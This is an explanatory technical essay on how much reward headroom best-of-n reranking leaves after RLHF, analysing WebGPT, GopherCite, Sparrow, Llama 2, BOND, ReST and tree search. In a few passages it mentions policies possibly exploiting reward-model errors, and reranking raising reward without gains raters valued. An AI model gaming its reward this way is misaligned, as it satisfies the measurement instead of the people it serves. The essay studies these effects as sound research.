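WebGPT's other explanation for the combined result is that reinforcement learning reduces the policy's entropy, so its samples are more alike and reranking has less to choose from. WebGPT used no entropy bonus, a common addition to PPO that rewards varied output, and relied on the KL penalty to keep entropy from collapsing.

The estimated headroom is consistent with this. For Gaussian rewards, H_64 is proportional to the standard deviation, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.43 would mean the standard deviation had shrunk by about 43%. An exact solution of the penalised objective wouldn't shrink the standard deviation of Gaussian rewards, but it could if the rewards had a ceiling.

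Lower entropy is the only one of the explanations that could accompany near-complete optimisation. A policy that had learned to write its best answer every time would have low entropy and almost no headroom, and its single answers would be about as good as the best of many answers from the cloned model. The RL model's single answers gained 0.32, less than half of the 0.75 gained by reranking 64 answers from the cloned model. If the RL model's answers had become more alike, they had converged on answers that were better than average but well short of the best available.

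Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the loss of variety directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised learning and then with PPO. For each of 500 posts they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 and calculated three scores:

- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
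- the difference in meaning between summaries, measured with sentence embeddings
- how often summaries contradict rather than imply one another, according to a language-inference model

The PPO model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's on the first two scores, but there was no meaningful difference on contradictions. Initial tests on instruction following also showed no meaningful differences. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, don't work well on longer answers.

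They also varied the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1.0, expecting that a stronger penalty would preserve more of the supervised model's variety. Instead, stronger penalties made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse. This is hard to reconcile with exact optimisation, because the optimal policy approaches the supervised model as the penalty grows. The result also weakens the case for relying on the penalty to prevent entropy collapse, as Nakano and colleagues did.

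Kirk and colleagues compared single answers from their PPO model with the best of 16 from the supervised model. Reranking won on summaries, as it had in WebGPT, but the PPO model won on instruction following. They don't explain the reversal, but note that both the tasks and the training procedures differed. They didn't rerank the PPO model's own answers, so they didn't measure its headroom.

### Later measurements of variety

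Two studies trace the variety of open models' answers through every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 16 answers per prompt from two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The Think version reasons step by step before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied the older OLMo 2. They measured how hard it is for a separate language model to predict an answer after reading nine others to the same prompt, and weighted the result by how plausible the answers are.

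The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety remained after each stage. The OLMo 2 row uses a set of general instructions. The two studies measure variety differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 | 68% | 59% | 58% |

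In all three models, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than any later stage, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed little. This is consistent with the result from Kirk and colleagues, who compared against the supervised model and so didn't count earlier losses. The final stage here also used rewards that can be checked automatically, and in Olmo 3 it had no KL penalty. DPO uses data closer to RLHF's, because it trains on preferences between answers, and it reduced variety in every row. Neither study includes PPO against a learned reward model, so Kirk and colleagues' result remains the closest evidence for WebGPT.

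The Olmo 3 results also show that one measure of variety can't substitute for another. On creative writing, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling more similar stories in more varied words. Headroom depends on the spread of rewards, which is different again, because two answers can differ in both wording and meaning and still receive the same reward. None of these studies measured that spread.

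Karouzos and colleagues link variety to the benefit of repeated sampling. Two of their models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems when given one attempt at each. The model with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15% from a majority vote over its samples, compared with 7% for the other. Voting uses no reward model, so this is only indirect evidence about reranking.

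### Many attempts in an unpredictable environment

Reranking also gives WebGPT more chances to find useful pages. The model has to choose each link before it can read the page and see whether it's useful. With 64 sessions it can visit many more sites, and the reward model scores the answers after those visits. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this, and the extra compute reranking uses for each question, may help explain why reranking the cloned model beat the RL model's single answers.

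This explains the difference between 68% and 58%, but not why the trained policy should have a small headroom. The RL model also gets 64 sessions when its answers are reranked, so it should benefit from the same luck. Even a perfectly optimised policy would leave headroom here because training can't teach it what an unopened page contains, so a small headroom would be more surprising than a large one.

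The web's unpredictability probably accounts for only part of the gain from reranking. Nakano and colleagues found that the answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in score than browsing did, though it had far fewer steps. In that phase the question and the quoted passages are already fixed, so the remaining variation comes from how the policy writes. Better training could in principle capture some of the reward that reranking gained there.

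### Tuning and early stopping

The last reason Nakano and colleagues give for the weaker RL result is that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and reranking doesn't. A badly tuned run would lower the quality of single answers but, if the samples stayed varied, would leave a large headroom for reranking. Poor tuning alone therefore can't explain a small headroom. It could explain why training added little after reranking, since a policy that has learned little of value would do little to improve the pool of samples.

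Nakano and colleagues also tuned the cloned model, using human evaluations and reward-model scores to choose its sampling temperature and the number of passes over the demonstrations. This alone closed much of the gap they had originally seen between the cloned and RL models. A lower temperature, for example, makes unlikely tokens rarer and so removes some of the mistakes that reinforcement learning would otherwise have to train away. If they had compared the RL model with a poorly tuned cloned model, they would have credited reinforcement learning with gains available from better sampling settings.

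The way Nakano and colleagues decided when to stop training is strong evidence that the policy was not close to fully optimised. At β = 0.02, the penalty for a KL divergence of 12 nats was only 0.24 reward points, and they relied partly on early stopping instead of tuning the penalty. For the largest model, they chose when to stop by comparing a couple of KL budgets in human evaluations, not by trying to maximise the reward model's score.

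By a rough calculation, the RL model could have improved much more at a KL divergence of 12 nats. If rewards are Gaussian, the cloned model's gain of 0.75 from best-of-64 reranking implies an effective standard deviation of about 0.32, with both figures in log-odds of human preference. The largest possible gain at a given KL divergence is the standard deviation times √(2 × KL), which is about 1.6 at 12 nats. With that gain, people would have preferred the RL model's single answers to the cloned model's about 83% of the time, compared with the 58% observed.

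The true limit may be much lower. The calculation extends the Gaussian to answers that the cloned model almost never writes, where the reward model's errors may be large, and it assumes that the policy can control its luck in browsing. But the shortfall is large enough to suggest that either people didn't value much of what PPO changed in the policy, or PPO was exploiting the reward model's errors. Either way, the RL model's smaller headroom doesn't show that training had found most of the answers people would have preferred.

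## GopherCite and Sparrow: reranking gains that survived training

In 2022 DeepMind published the two-by-two comparison for two more systems, GopherCite and Sparrow. GopherCite answers single questions and supports each answer with a quotation, while Sparrow holds conversations and can search the web. In both systems, reranking raised the trained policy's human ratings by at least 10 percentage points. In WebGPT, by contrast, the trained policy had no clear advantage once both policies were reranked. The published results are human ratings rather than reward-model scores, so they show that reranking still helped but leave the size of H_n uncertain.

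### How GopherCite trains and reranks

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduces GopherCite, which is built from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite sends the question to Google Search, reads a retrieved page, and writes a claim followed by a verbatim quotation from that page. Raters call the answer plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and supported if the quotation is enough to convince them that the whole claim is true. The main result is the percentage of answers that are both plausible and supported.

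The reference policy was a supervised model trained on answers that raters had approved. Menick and colleagues stopped this training after only 60 steps, partly to preserve the variety of the original model's output. This probably gave reranking more varied answers to choose from before reinforcement learning began.

Menick and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers. They generated 5,817 of these pairs automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, instead of using model answers, to make the reward model better at checking evidence. They also trained it to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible.

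The reinforcement learning used advantage actor-critic (A2C). A value model predicts the final reward from the unfinished answer, and each update makes tokens more likely if the answer scored higher than predicted. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model. The same reward model later reranked the samples, as the definition of H_n requires, although training also penalised badly formatted quotations.

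GopherCite retrieves up to ten pages and rotates through them, writing each answer from a single page. The definition doesn't account for this variation between samples. With 64 samples, the system writes at least six answers from each page, so reranking selects a page as well as an answer. Training can't remove the part of the gain that comes from selecting a page, as with WebGPT's browsing.

### Gains before and after reinforcement learning

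Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries that mostly have short factual answers, and 121 from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum (ELI5), which need longer explanations.

| Questions and policy | One sample | Reranked | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, supervised | 50.4% | 80.0% (n = 64) | 29.6 |
| Natural Questions, RL | 60.9% | 74.8% (n = 64) | 13.9 |
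| ELI5, supervised | 36.4% | 57.9% (n = 64) | 21.5 |
| ELI5, RL | 46.3% | 66.9% (n = 16) | 20.6 |

Each percentage has a 90% interval of ±6 to 8 points. If we treat the percentages as independent, each gain has an interval of about ±10 points. Both gains for the trained policy are larger than that, so reranking very likely helped it on both sets. Reinforcement learning roughly halved the gain on Natural Questions, but the size of that 15.7-point fall is very uncertain, with an interval of ±14 points. The gain on ELI5 was almost unchanged.

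The best combination differs between the sets. On Natural Questions, the reranked supervised model beat the reranked RL model by 5.2 points, or six questions out of 115. On ELI5, the RL model led by 9.0 points, or 11 questions out of 121. Neither lead is clearly distinguishable from chance, and the 14.2-point swing between the sets only just exceeds its interval of ±13.6. All four systems answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise, and Menick and colleagues released the rated samples it would need.

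There are other reasons to be cautious about the ELI5 result. Menick and colleagues reported n = 16 for the RL model because it had performed best when they tested different sample budgets on the same questions, which tends to inflate the winning score. When raters compared 64-sample versions of both models with popular human-written answers from Reddit, they preferred the RL model's answers 42.9% of the time and the supervised model's 41.7%, a negligible difference.

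Ratings can also shift between evaluations. The Sparrow paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), reports that GopherCite's best of 16 scored 59% when re-evaluated on the ELI5 test set with the same procedure, down from 66.9% originally. That drop is almost as large as the RL model's lead, so only ratings from the same round of evaluation can safely be compared. Still, the RL model led on ELI5 at every sample budget that Menick and colleagues tried.

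### Why the two question sets disagree

Menick and colleagues suggest two reasons for the RL model's weaker reranked result on Natural Questions. The first, also suggested for WebGPT, is that reinforcement learning made its samples less varied. They didn't measure variety, and a general loss of variety should also have reduced the gain on ELI5. However, the loss may matter more for short answers. When the answer is a single name, a policy can give the same wrong name in all 64 samples, whereas longer explanations still differ in what they include and quote.

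Their other suggestion is the mix of training questions. Reinforcement learning used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, so it may have tuned the policy mainly for explanations. But single answers improved by about 10 points on both sets, which would be surprising if training had largely neglected Natural Questions. The mix could still have narrowed the range of short answers without making the typical one worse.

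A ceiling on scores probably contributed too. The reference answers supplied with Natural Questions, paired with their own evidence, were supported and plausible only 83.5% of the time. The reranked supervised model had already reached 80.0%, so reinforcement learning had little room to improve on it. Of the 15.7-point fall in the reranking gain, 10.5 points come from better single answers, which is what training is supposed to achieve, and only 5.2 come from a lower reranked score.

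The reward model was also probably a better judge of short answers, because its training data included 17,954 comparisons from Natural Questions but only 5,338 from ELI5. On Natural Questions, performance was best with 64 samples, although each additional sample helped less. On ELI5, it was best with 16, and the RL model's answers became less plausible as the number of candidates grew. The expected reward of the selected answer can't fall as candidates are added, so the extra selection on ELI5 was increasing reward in ways that raters didn't value.

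### Sparrow's score and its mixed pool of candidates

Sparrow is built on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and has to satisfy two kinds of judgement. A preference model predicts which reply people would choose, and a rule model estimates whether a reply follows each of 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. Glaese and colleagues combine them into one reranking score:

score = σ(p − p̄) × (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_k)^(1/k).

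Here p is the reply's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score on validation data, and c_i is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i of k. The first factor turns the preference score into a number between 0 and 1. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

A reply one point above the average preference score, with a rule factor of 0.9, gets 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.66. A reply two points above average, with a rule factor of 0.7, gets 0.88 × 0.7 = 0.62 and ranks lower. But the penalty for breaking just one rule is fairly mild. If a reply has a 1% chance of following one rule and a 99% chance of following each of the other 22, its rule factor is still 0.81.

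When Sparrow draws eight samples, it writes four replies without searching. It also writes two search queries, takes two results from each, and writes one reply from each result. Reranking then picks one of the eight replies, which determines both the wording and whether Sparrow shows evidence.

Glaese and colleagues trained the policy with A2C, starting from a supervised model, but the training reward differed from the reranking score. The training reward *adds* a normalised preference score to the normalised average of the rule scores, then subtracts penalties for length and bad formatting. It also uses two preference models, while reranking uses only one. A policy that perfectly maximised the training reward could therefore still gain from reranking because the two scores rank some replies differently, and that part of Sparrow's gain isn't headroom in the strict sense.

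### Sparrow's results

When Sparrow gave evidence with a reply, raters judged whether the reply was supported and plausible. They also judged whether each turn in the conversation needed evidence. The last column multiplies the two published rates to estimate how often a turn that needed evidence got a supported and plausible reply with evidence.

| Policy | Samples | Supported and plausible | Evidence shown when needed | Product |
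|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Supervised | 8 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| RL | 2 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| RL | 8 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Reranking eight samples raised the supervised model's rate by 19 points, and going from two samples to eight raised the RL model's rate by 10. Glaese and colleagues label the margins on these rates as 90% intervals, but the values match one standard error, so the true 90% intervals are about 1.6 times wider. Even with the wider intervals, the RL model's gain is about 10 ± 6 points, again treating the rates as independent.

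Measured by the product, the RL model gains only about 6 points, and the reranked supervised model scores slightly higher than the reranked RL model. This is a rough check, because Sparrow is sometimes right to withhold evidence. For instance, the rules may require it to decline a medical question.

The RL baseline already includes some reranking. Glaese and colleagues use the reranker to choose whether the RL model searches, so even the baseline compares two replies, one with evidence and one without. For the supervised model, they instead compare the likelihoods it assigns to a search query and a direct reply. The 10-point gain therefore leaves out whatever the RL model gained from its second sample. If all the samples came from one Gaussian reward distribution, going from two samples to eight would give about 60% of the gain from one to eight. The full gain would then be near 17 points,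 close to the supervised model's 19, though Sparrow's mix of replies with and without evidence doesn't fit the assumption well.

Glaese and colleagues describe reinforcement learning and reranking as complementary, based on a different measure. Raters chose between a reply from the model being tested and replies from two prompt-only baselines, one that always searched and one that never did. Reranking increased how often raters chose the tested model, whether it was prompted, supervised or trained with reinforcement learning. When it reranked eight samples, the RL model did best overall on preference and on resisting attempts to make it break rules. Those attempts succeeded 8% of the time.

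The supported-and-plausible rates are weaker evidence for the claim. When both models rerank eight samples, reinforcement learning adds 2 points, with an interval of about ±6. As in WebGPT, reinforcement learning adds little on this measure when reranking is already used, though reranking still helps the trained policy.

### From human ratings to reward headroom

To infer H_n from these gains, we need to know how ratings change with reward. For one prompt and one policy, let g(r) be the probability that raters approve an answer with reward r. Best-of-n reranking selects answers only by reward, so a selected answer with reward r still has probability g(r) of approval. The gain in human approval is therefore the expected value of g for the highest-reward answer among n samples minus that for a single sample.

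If g rises by at most L per point of reward, the gain in approval is at most L × H_n, so H_n is at least the gain divided by L. Suppose one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of approval by at most e (about 2.7). Then L is 1/4, and GopherCite's reranking gains after reinforcement learning imply a headroom of at least 0.56 on Natural Questions and 0.82 on ELI5. But nobody has published L for either system, so these figures only illustrate the method.

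There is no corresponding upper limit, because g may be flat at high rewards. This could happen if raters already approve nearly every answer, or if the extra reward is reward-model error, as it may have been in WebGPT.

Comparing headroom before and after training is harder still, because reinforcement learning can change g. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors may get the same reward for worse answers. On ELI5, reranking added 21.5 points of approval before training and 20.6 after. If a point of reward corresponded to 20 points of approval before training but only 10 after, those nearly equal gains would mean headroom had roughly doubled, from about 1.1 to 2.1 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues found similar ratings for PPO and best-of-n at equal reward, which suggests that g can stay about the same after training, but they didn't show the data, and the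 comparison didn't include a reranked PPO policy.

Scores near a ceiling distort the comparison even if g stays the same. On a logistic scale, one extra point raises a 50% approval rate to 73%, but an 80% rate only to 92%. This compression doesn't seem to fully explain GopherCite's results on Natural Questions. In log-odds, the reranking gain still falls by about half, from 1.37 before training to 0.65 after.

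Rater errors usually make gains look smaller. If raters randomly reversed 10% of their verdicts, a true gain of 25 points would appear as 20. Glaese and colleagues report that raters agreed on the preferred reply only 67% of the time in three-way comparisons. Menick and colleagues took a majority vote among several raters, which removes some of the random error but not mistakes that raters share.

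Reranking can instead look better than it is when the reward model shares the raters' mistakes, because it learns from the same kinds of judgement that they make. Menick and colleagues tested the supervised model, reranking 16 samples per question, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters accepted the answer as supported.

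Human ratings do have one advantage over H_n in that they don't depend on the reward's scale. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, any increasing transformation of the reward leaves best-of-n's choices unchanged. GopherCite could have reported both measures with little extra work, since its reranker had to score all 64 answers anyway.

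## Llama 2: the gap between the best and the typical sample

Human ratings left the size of GopherCite's and Sparrow's headroom uncertain. In 2023 Meta published a measurement in reward units for Llama 2, a family of openly released language models with chat versions of up to 70 billion parameters. Meta drew up to 100 answers per prompt and plotted how the highest reward grew with the number of samples. Reranking worked best on the RLHF model at temperatures above 1, so measuring at a fixed lower temperature would miss some of its headroom. Meta then fine-tuned the model on its best samples, which generally uses up only part of the headroom.

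### The maximum and the median

Meta sampled answers to each of its training prompts, scored them with a reward model, and recorded the highest and median scores. Averaged over prompts, the highest score rises with the number of samples while the median stays level. Meta interpreted the gap between the two as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer.

H_n can differ from that distance because it subtracts the mean rather than the median. The two measures agree when the mean equals the median, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8, where both are 1.0. If the worst answer instead scored −2.2, the median would still be 1.0 and the best answer would still be 0.8 above it, but the mean would drop to 0.4, so H_4 would be 1.4.

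The difference matters for Llama 2 because Meta reports that successive versions gave fewer of the worst answers. If training only turned the −2.2 back into 0.2, H_4 would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and the gap between maximum and median wouldn't change. H_n also better predicts what fine-tuning can gain, because a model that learned to reproduce the best-of-n answers perfectly would raise its average reward by H_n.

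The maximum curve is enough to recover H_n. With one sample, the maximum is that sample's reward, so the curve starts at the mean, and its rise above the mean at n samples is H_n. Meta published the curves only as plots, so their values can only be read approximately. The curves cover only training prompts, and headroom on other prompts may differ.

### Why the temperature matters

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 make rare tokens more likely. Meta plotted the maximum-reward curves at several temperatures for its supervised model and an RLHF model, and found that the best temperature changed during training. For the RLHF model, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 samples.

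A simple example shows why training can have this effect. Suppose the supervised policy chooses among three next words with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and only the rarest leads to an excellent answer. Training then sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1.25 and rescaling, which reduces the 5% to 2.8%. At temperature 1, the chance that ten samples include the rare word falls from about 40% to 25%. The sharpened policy can still produce the excellent answer, but measuring at temperature 1 would understate the headroom. Sampling at temperature 1.25 exactly reverses the sharpening. Real RLHF also changes which words the policy prefers, and raising the temperature can't reverse that change.

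A higher temperature also produces more mistakes, so the best temperature depends on how many samples are drawn. If rewards are Gaussian, the best of 10 samples is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. The table applies these factors to invented means and standard deviations for one policy at two temperatures.

| Temperature | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
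|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.72 | 2.30 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 lowers the mean reward but raises the best-of-10 reward. H_10 rises from 0.62 to 0.92, but 0.20 of the 0.92 comes from the typical answer getting worse. Someone who normally takes one answer at temperature 1 would gain 1.72 − 1.00 = 0.72 by switching to the best of 10 at temperature 1.25. The most useful figure is therefore the best-of-n reward at the temperature that maximizes it, minus the mean reward at the temperature used for single answers. With 100 samples, this figure is 1.30 in this example, compared with 1.00 if both rewards are measured at temperature 1.

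This effect may have contributed to WebGPT's small headroom, since Nakano and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature for their cloned model.

One temperature may not suit every prompt either. Meta measured how much the wording overlapped among 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. After RLHF, answers to creative prompts still became more varied as the temperature rose, while answers to factual prompts stayed much the same. Raising the temperature would therefore add little headroom on factual prompts, where more of the samples are near-copies with near-identical rewards.

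### Recent measurements at several temperatures

Open post-training reports from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to include reward curves like Meta's. The closest recent results come from mathematics, where a program can check each answer. These results are given as pass@n, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among n samples. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, pass@n is the best-of-n reward.

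Higher temperatures don't always help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested an RL-trained, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. Its pass@256 was 58.3% at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The lead at 0.6 is only three or four problems, so the ranking is tentative.

The paper also tested a hybrid of the trained model and its base model. The hybrid samples from the base model unless the two models disagree on the next token, in which case it takes the trained model's most likely token. This raised pass@256 to 67.5%, about 6 points above the trained model's best result. By combining the trained model's key decisions with the base model's variety, the hybrid reached solutions that sampling the trained model had missed at all three temperatures.

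Comparisons between policies can also depend on temperature. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared another RL-trained version of the same model, Polaris-4B-Preview, with its base model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Drawing more samples at one temperature narrowed the base model's deficit but never closed it. With its samples spread over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, the base model solved 27 problems, as many as the trained model. However, the researchers ran the trained model only at 1.4, its recommended setting, so it might have solved more problems with samples from other temperatures.

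### Turning the gap into training data

Meta used the measured gap to improve the model through rejection-sampling fine-tuning:

1. Draw several answers to each prompt from the latest model.
2. Score them with the best reward model available and keep the highest-scoring answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.
4. Collect new human comparisons, update the reward model and repeat.

People supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Meta updated the reward model because its accuracy can drop quickly on answers unlike those it has seen. Comparing the headroom of two policy versions would require rescoring both sets of answers with the same reward model, because an update can change the reward scale.

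Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through this process. The smaller chat models learned from its selected answers, so they could in principle exceed the best of their own samples.

Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version, then began running PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again. Rejection sampling draws many answers per prompt from a model that stays fixed during the round, while PPO draws one answer per prompt from a model that changes with every update. Meta notes that this difference matters less when rejection sampling is repeated, because each round starts from an improved model.

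The third version of the model improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta had trained it only on answers from the second version, and selection can't recover a skill missing from the samples. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports a considerable improvement but gives no figures.

Meta started each new version from the base model, which probably made the rhyming problem worse, because each version had to relearn its skills from the selected answers. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) also fine-tunes from the base model in each round, to limit drift. The loss on poems would be easy to miss in an average H_n, because gains on other prompts can hide it.

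### What remains after perfect imitation

If fine-tuning worked perfectly, a single answer from the new policy would be as good as the best of n from the old one. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), whose *BOND* method trains a policy to reproduce best-of-n answers directly, point out that taking the best of n answers from such a policy is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original. The new policy's headroom is therefore the original policy's best-of-n² reward minus its best-of-n reward, a difference that is normally positive.

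The table shows this for n = 16, using the three reward distributions from the discussion of the penalised optimum.

| Rewards under the original policy | Mean reward, before → after | H_16, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 → 1.77 | 1.77 → 1.06 |
| Right or wrong (1 or 0), 20% right | 0.20 → 0.97 | 0.77 → 0.03 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 → 3.38 | 2.38 → 2.74 |

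With Gaussian rewards, one perfect round removes about 40% of the headroom, and a second would reduce it only to about 0.80. With right-or-wrong rewards, one round removes nearly all the headroom. With exponential rewards, the headroom grows, as it did at the penalised optimum.

Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n exactly optimises a penalised objective with β = 1/(n−1). Apart from a correction for repeated answers, the reward in that objective is the logarithm of the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much reward as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so the objective mainly discourages bad answers.

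Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model to imitate the best of 4, 8 or 16 answers from a fixed starting policy. Its average reward soon levelled off, earliest with the best of 4. When the model instead imitated the best of 2 or 4 answers from a policy updated every 1,000 steps, its reward kept rising. These curves track the average reward of single answers, so they show how much reward training gained but not how much it left unclaimed.

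Meta's form of fine-tuning probably captures less of the gap than perfect imitation would. Sessa and colleagues classify it as minimising the forward KL divergence, which encourages a policy to cover every answer in the target distribution, including the mediocre ones. In their tests, minimising the forward divergence alone produced answers that ranked lower by reward than minimising the reverse divergence, either alone or together with the forward one.

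### Reranking after training on selected samples

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reranking still helps after this kind of training. ReST draws many translations of each sentence, discards those below a reward threshold and fine-tunes the policy on the rest. It then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the same pool, before drawing a new pool from the improved policy.

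On a German–English dataset, the supervised model's average reward was 70.9 out of 100. Four rounds of filtering on one pool of samples raised it to 77.8. As in the BOND experiments, fresh samples from the better policy allowed further progress, and three rounds of filtering on this second pool raised the average to 83.1.

Training on selected samples with ReST raised the models' reward before reranking, and reranking still helped. When Gulcehre and colleagues reranked samples from the finished models, every version trained with ReST gained as much as the supervised model did. The best version needed fewer than 10 samples to match the supervised model with 200. A version trained with three rounds of filtering reached the maximum possible reward with 200 samples.

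Equal gains can't continue at every sample budget because the reward is capped at 100. A policy that averages 77.8 can gain at most 22.2 points, while the supervised model has room for 29.1. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee a perfect translation. The reward model sometimes gave a higher score when a sentence was repeated, and human raters ranked the ReST versions differently than the reward model did. Gulcehre and colleagues recommend drawing only one pool if the goal is high human ratings, even though further pools raise the reward.

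The filtering rule also affects where headroom remains. Meta kept the best answer to every prompt, even if it was poor. A single threshold for all sentences may leave no training examples for the hardest ones, and training would then do little to reduce the headroom on them. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping the top answers for each sentence instead and found generally similar average rewards, but they didn't report results separately for hard sentences.

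### When the gap closes from above

Headroom can also shrink because the best samples get worse. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on its own solutions to mathematics problems. In each of nine rounds, they drew 32 solutions per problem at temperature 1 and kept those with the correct final answer.

The model's single answers improved, but by less and less. The share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples rose at first, then fell almost to the level of ordinary supervised training. This narrowed the gap between the best and the typical sample, since typical answers were better and reranking could solve fewer problems. The solutions also became much less varied, except when Zeng and colleagues added a reward model that judged each step of the reasoning.

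They address this by choosing a new sampling temperature and reward threshold before each round, based on a small set of training problems. They aim for settings that yield many correct solutions and few wrong ones. Meta had also concluded that the temperature needs adjusting as training proceeds.

If a developer plans to rerank anyway, closing the gap may be the wrong goal. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains the policy so that the answer selected from n samples is good, regardless of the quality of the others. The policy can then try risky approaches that usually fail, so a large H_n may result from successful training. The drawback is that every update needs n samples per prompt. To reduce this sampling, the paper trains a second model with BOND to imitate the selected answers, so that one sample can replace n.

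## Tree search found gains that reranking missed

Nearly all the headroom figures so far came from drawing complete answers and keeping the best one. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) instead searched among continuations while the policy was still writing. When they steered the sentiment of short texts, search raised a PPO-trained policy's success rate from 52% to 87%. Reranking 50 samples with the value model gave no gain, and reranking with the reward model gave a little over half the gain from search. Measured headroom therefore depends on the search method. However, in their one test on an RLHF chatbot, search raised the mean reward only from 1.72 to 1.75.

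### One simulation

Like the algorithm that trained GopherCite, PPO trains a value model to score unfinished answers. In this case, the model predicts the reward minus KL penalties. Developers normally discard it after training, but Liu and colleagues use it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo.

Each node s in the search tree is the prompt plus the text so far, and each branch adds one token a. The method tracks how often it has visited each node, N(s), the node's average value, V̄(s), and the estimated return from each branch, Q(s, a). Before writing a token it runs a fixed number of simulations, each with four stages:

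1. Select: starting from the current text, follow branches down to an unexplored node. At each step, take the token with the highest Q(s, a) + c × π(a|s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)), where s′ is the node that a leads to and c sets the weight on exploration.
2. Expand: add a branch for each of the k tokens that the policy makes most probable at the new node.
3. Evaluate: take the value model's prediction as the node's value, without writing the rest of the answer.
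4. Back up: update every node on the path. Q(s, a) becomes r(s, a) + γV̄(s′), where r(s, a) is the reward for that token and γ is a discount factor. V̄(s) becomes the average of its branches' Q values, weighted by visits, and N(s) rises by one.

After the last simulation, the method picks the next token according to how often it visited each branch. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

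Standard tree search starts the Q value of an unvisited branch at zero. Liu and colleagues start it at the parent node's value, because Q values from PPO can reach the tens, and an unvisited branch at zero would look much worse than the visited ones. In one example, the policy was meant to write a positive continuation of "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". Its most probable next word was "bad", but the search chose "person".

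An example with invented numbers shows how the starting value of Q affects this choice. Suppose the parent has a value of 20 and four visits. "Bad" has a probability of 0.6, three visits and a Q of 18, while "person" has a probability of 0.2 and no visits. With c = 8, "bad" scores 18 + 8 × 0.6 × 2/4 = 20.4. If "person" starts with a Q of zero, it scores only 3.2 and stays below "bad" for more than 100 further visits. If it starts with a Q of 20, it scores 23.2 and the search tries it next. If the value model then gives it a value of 24, the parent's average becomes (3 × 18 + 24)/4 = 19.5, ignoring the KL penalty and discounting.

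In the sentiment experiments, the best success rate without this change was 80%, compared with 87% with it.

### What the search optimises

The reward for each token is −β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Without discounting, these rewards add up to q(y), the penalised reward from the discussion of the penalised optimum. The search therefore optimises for the training objective rather than the raw reward.

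This makes its gains easier to interpret than H_n. At the penalised optimum every complete answer has the same q, and Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, give the matching identity for single tokens:

β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = V*(s′) − V*(s).

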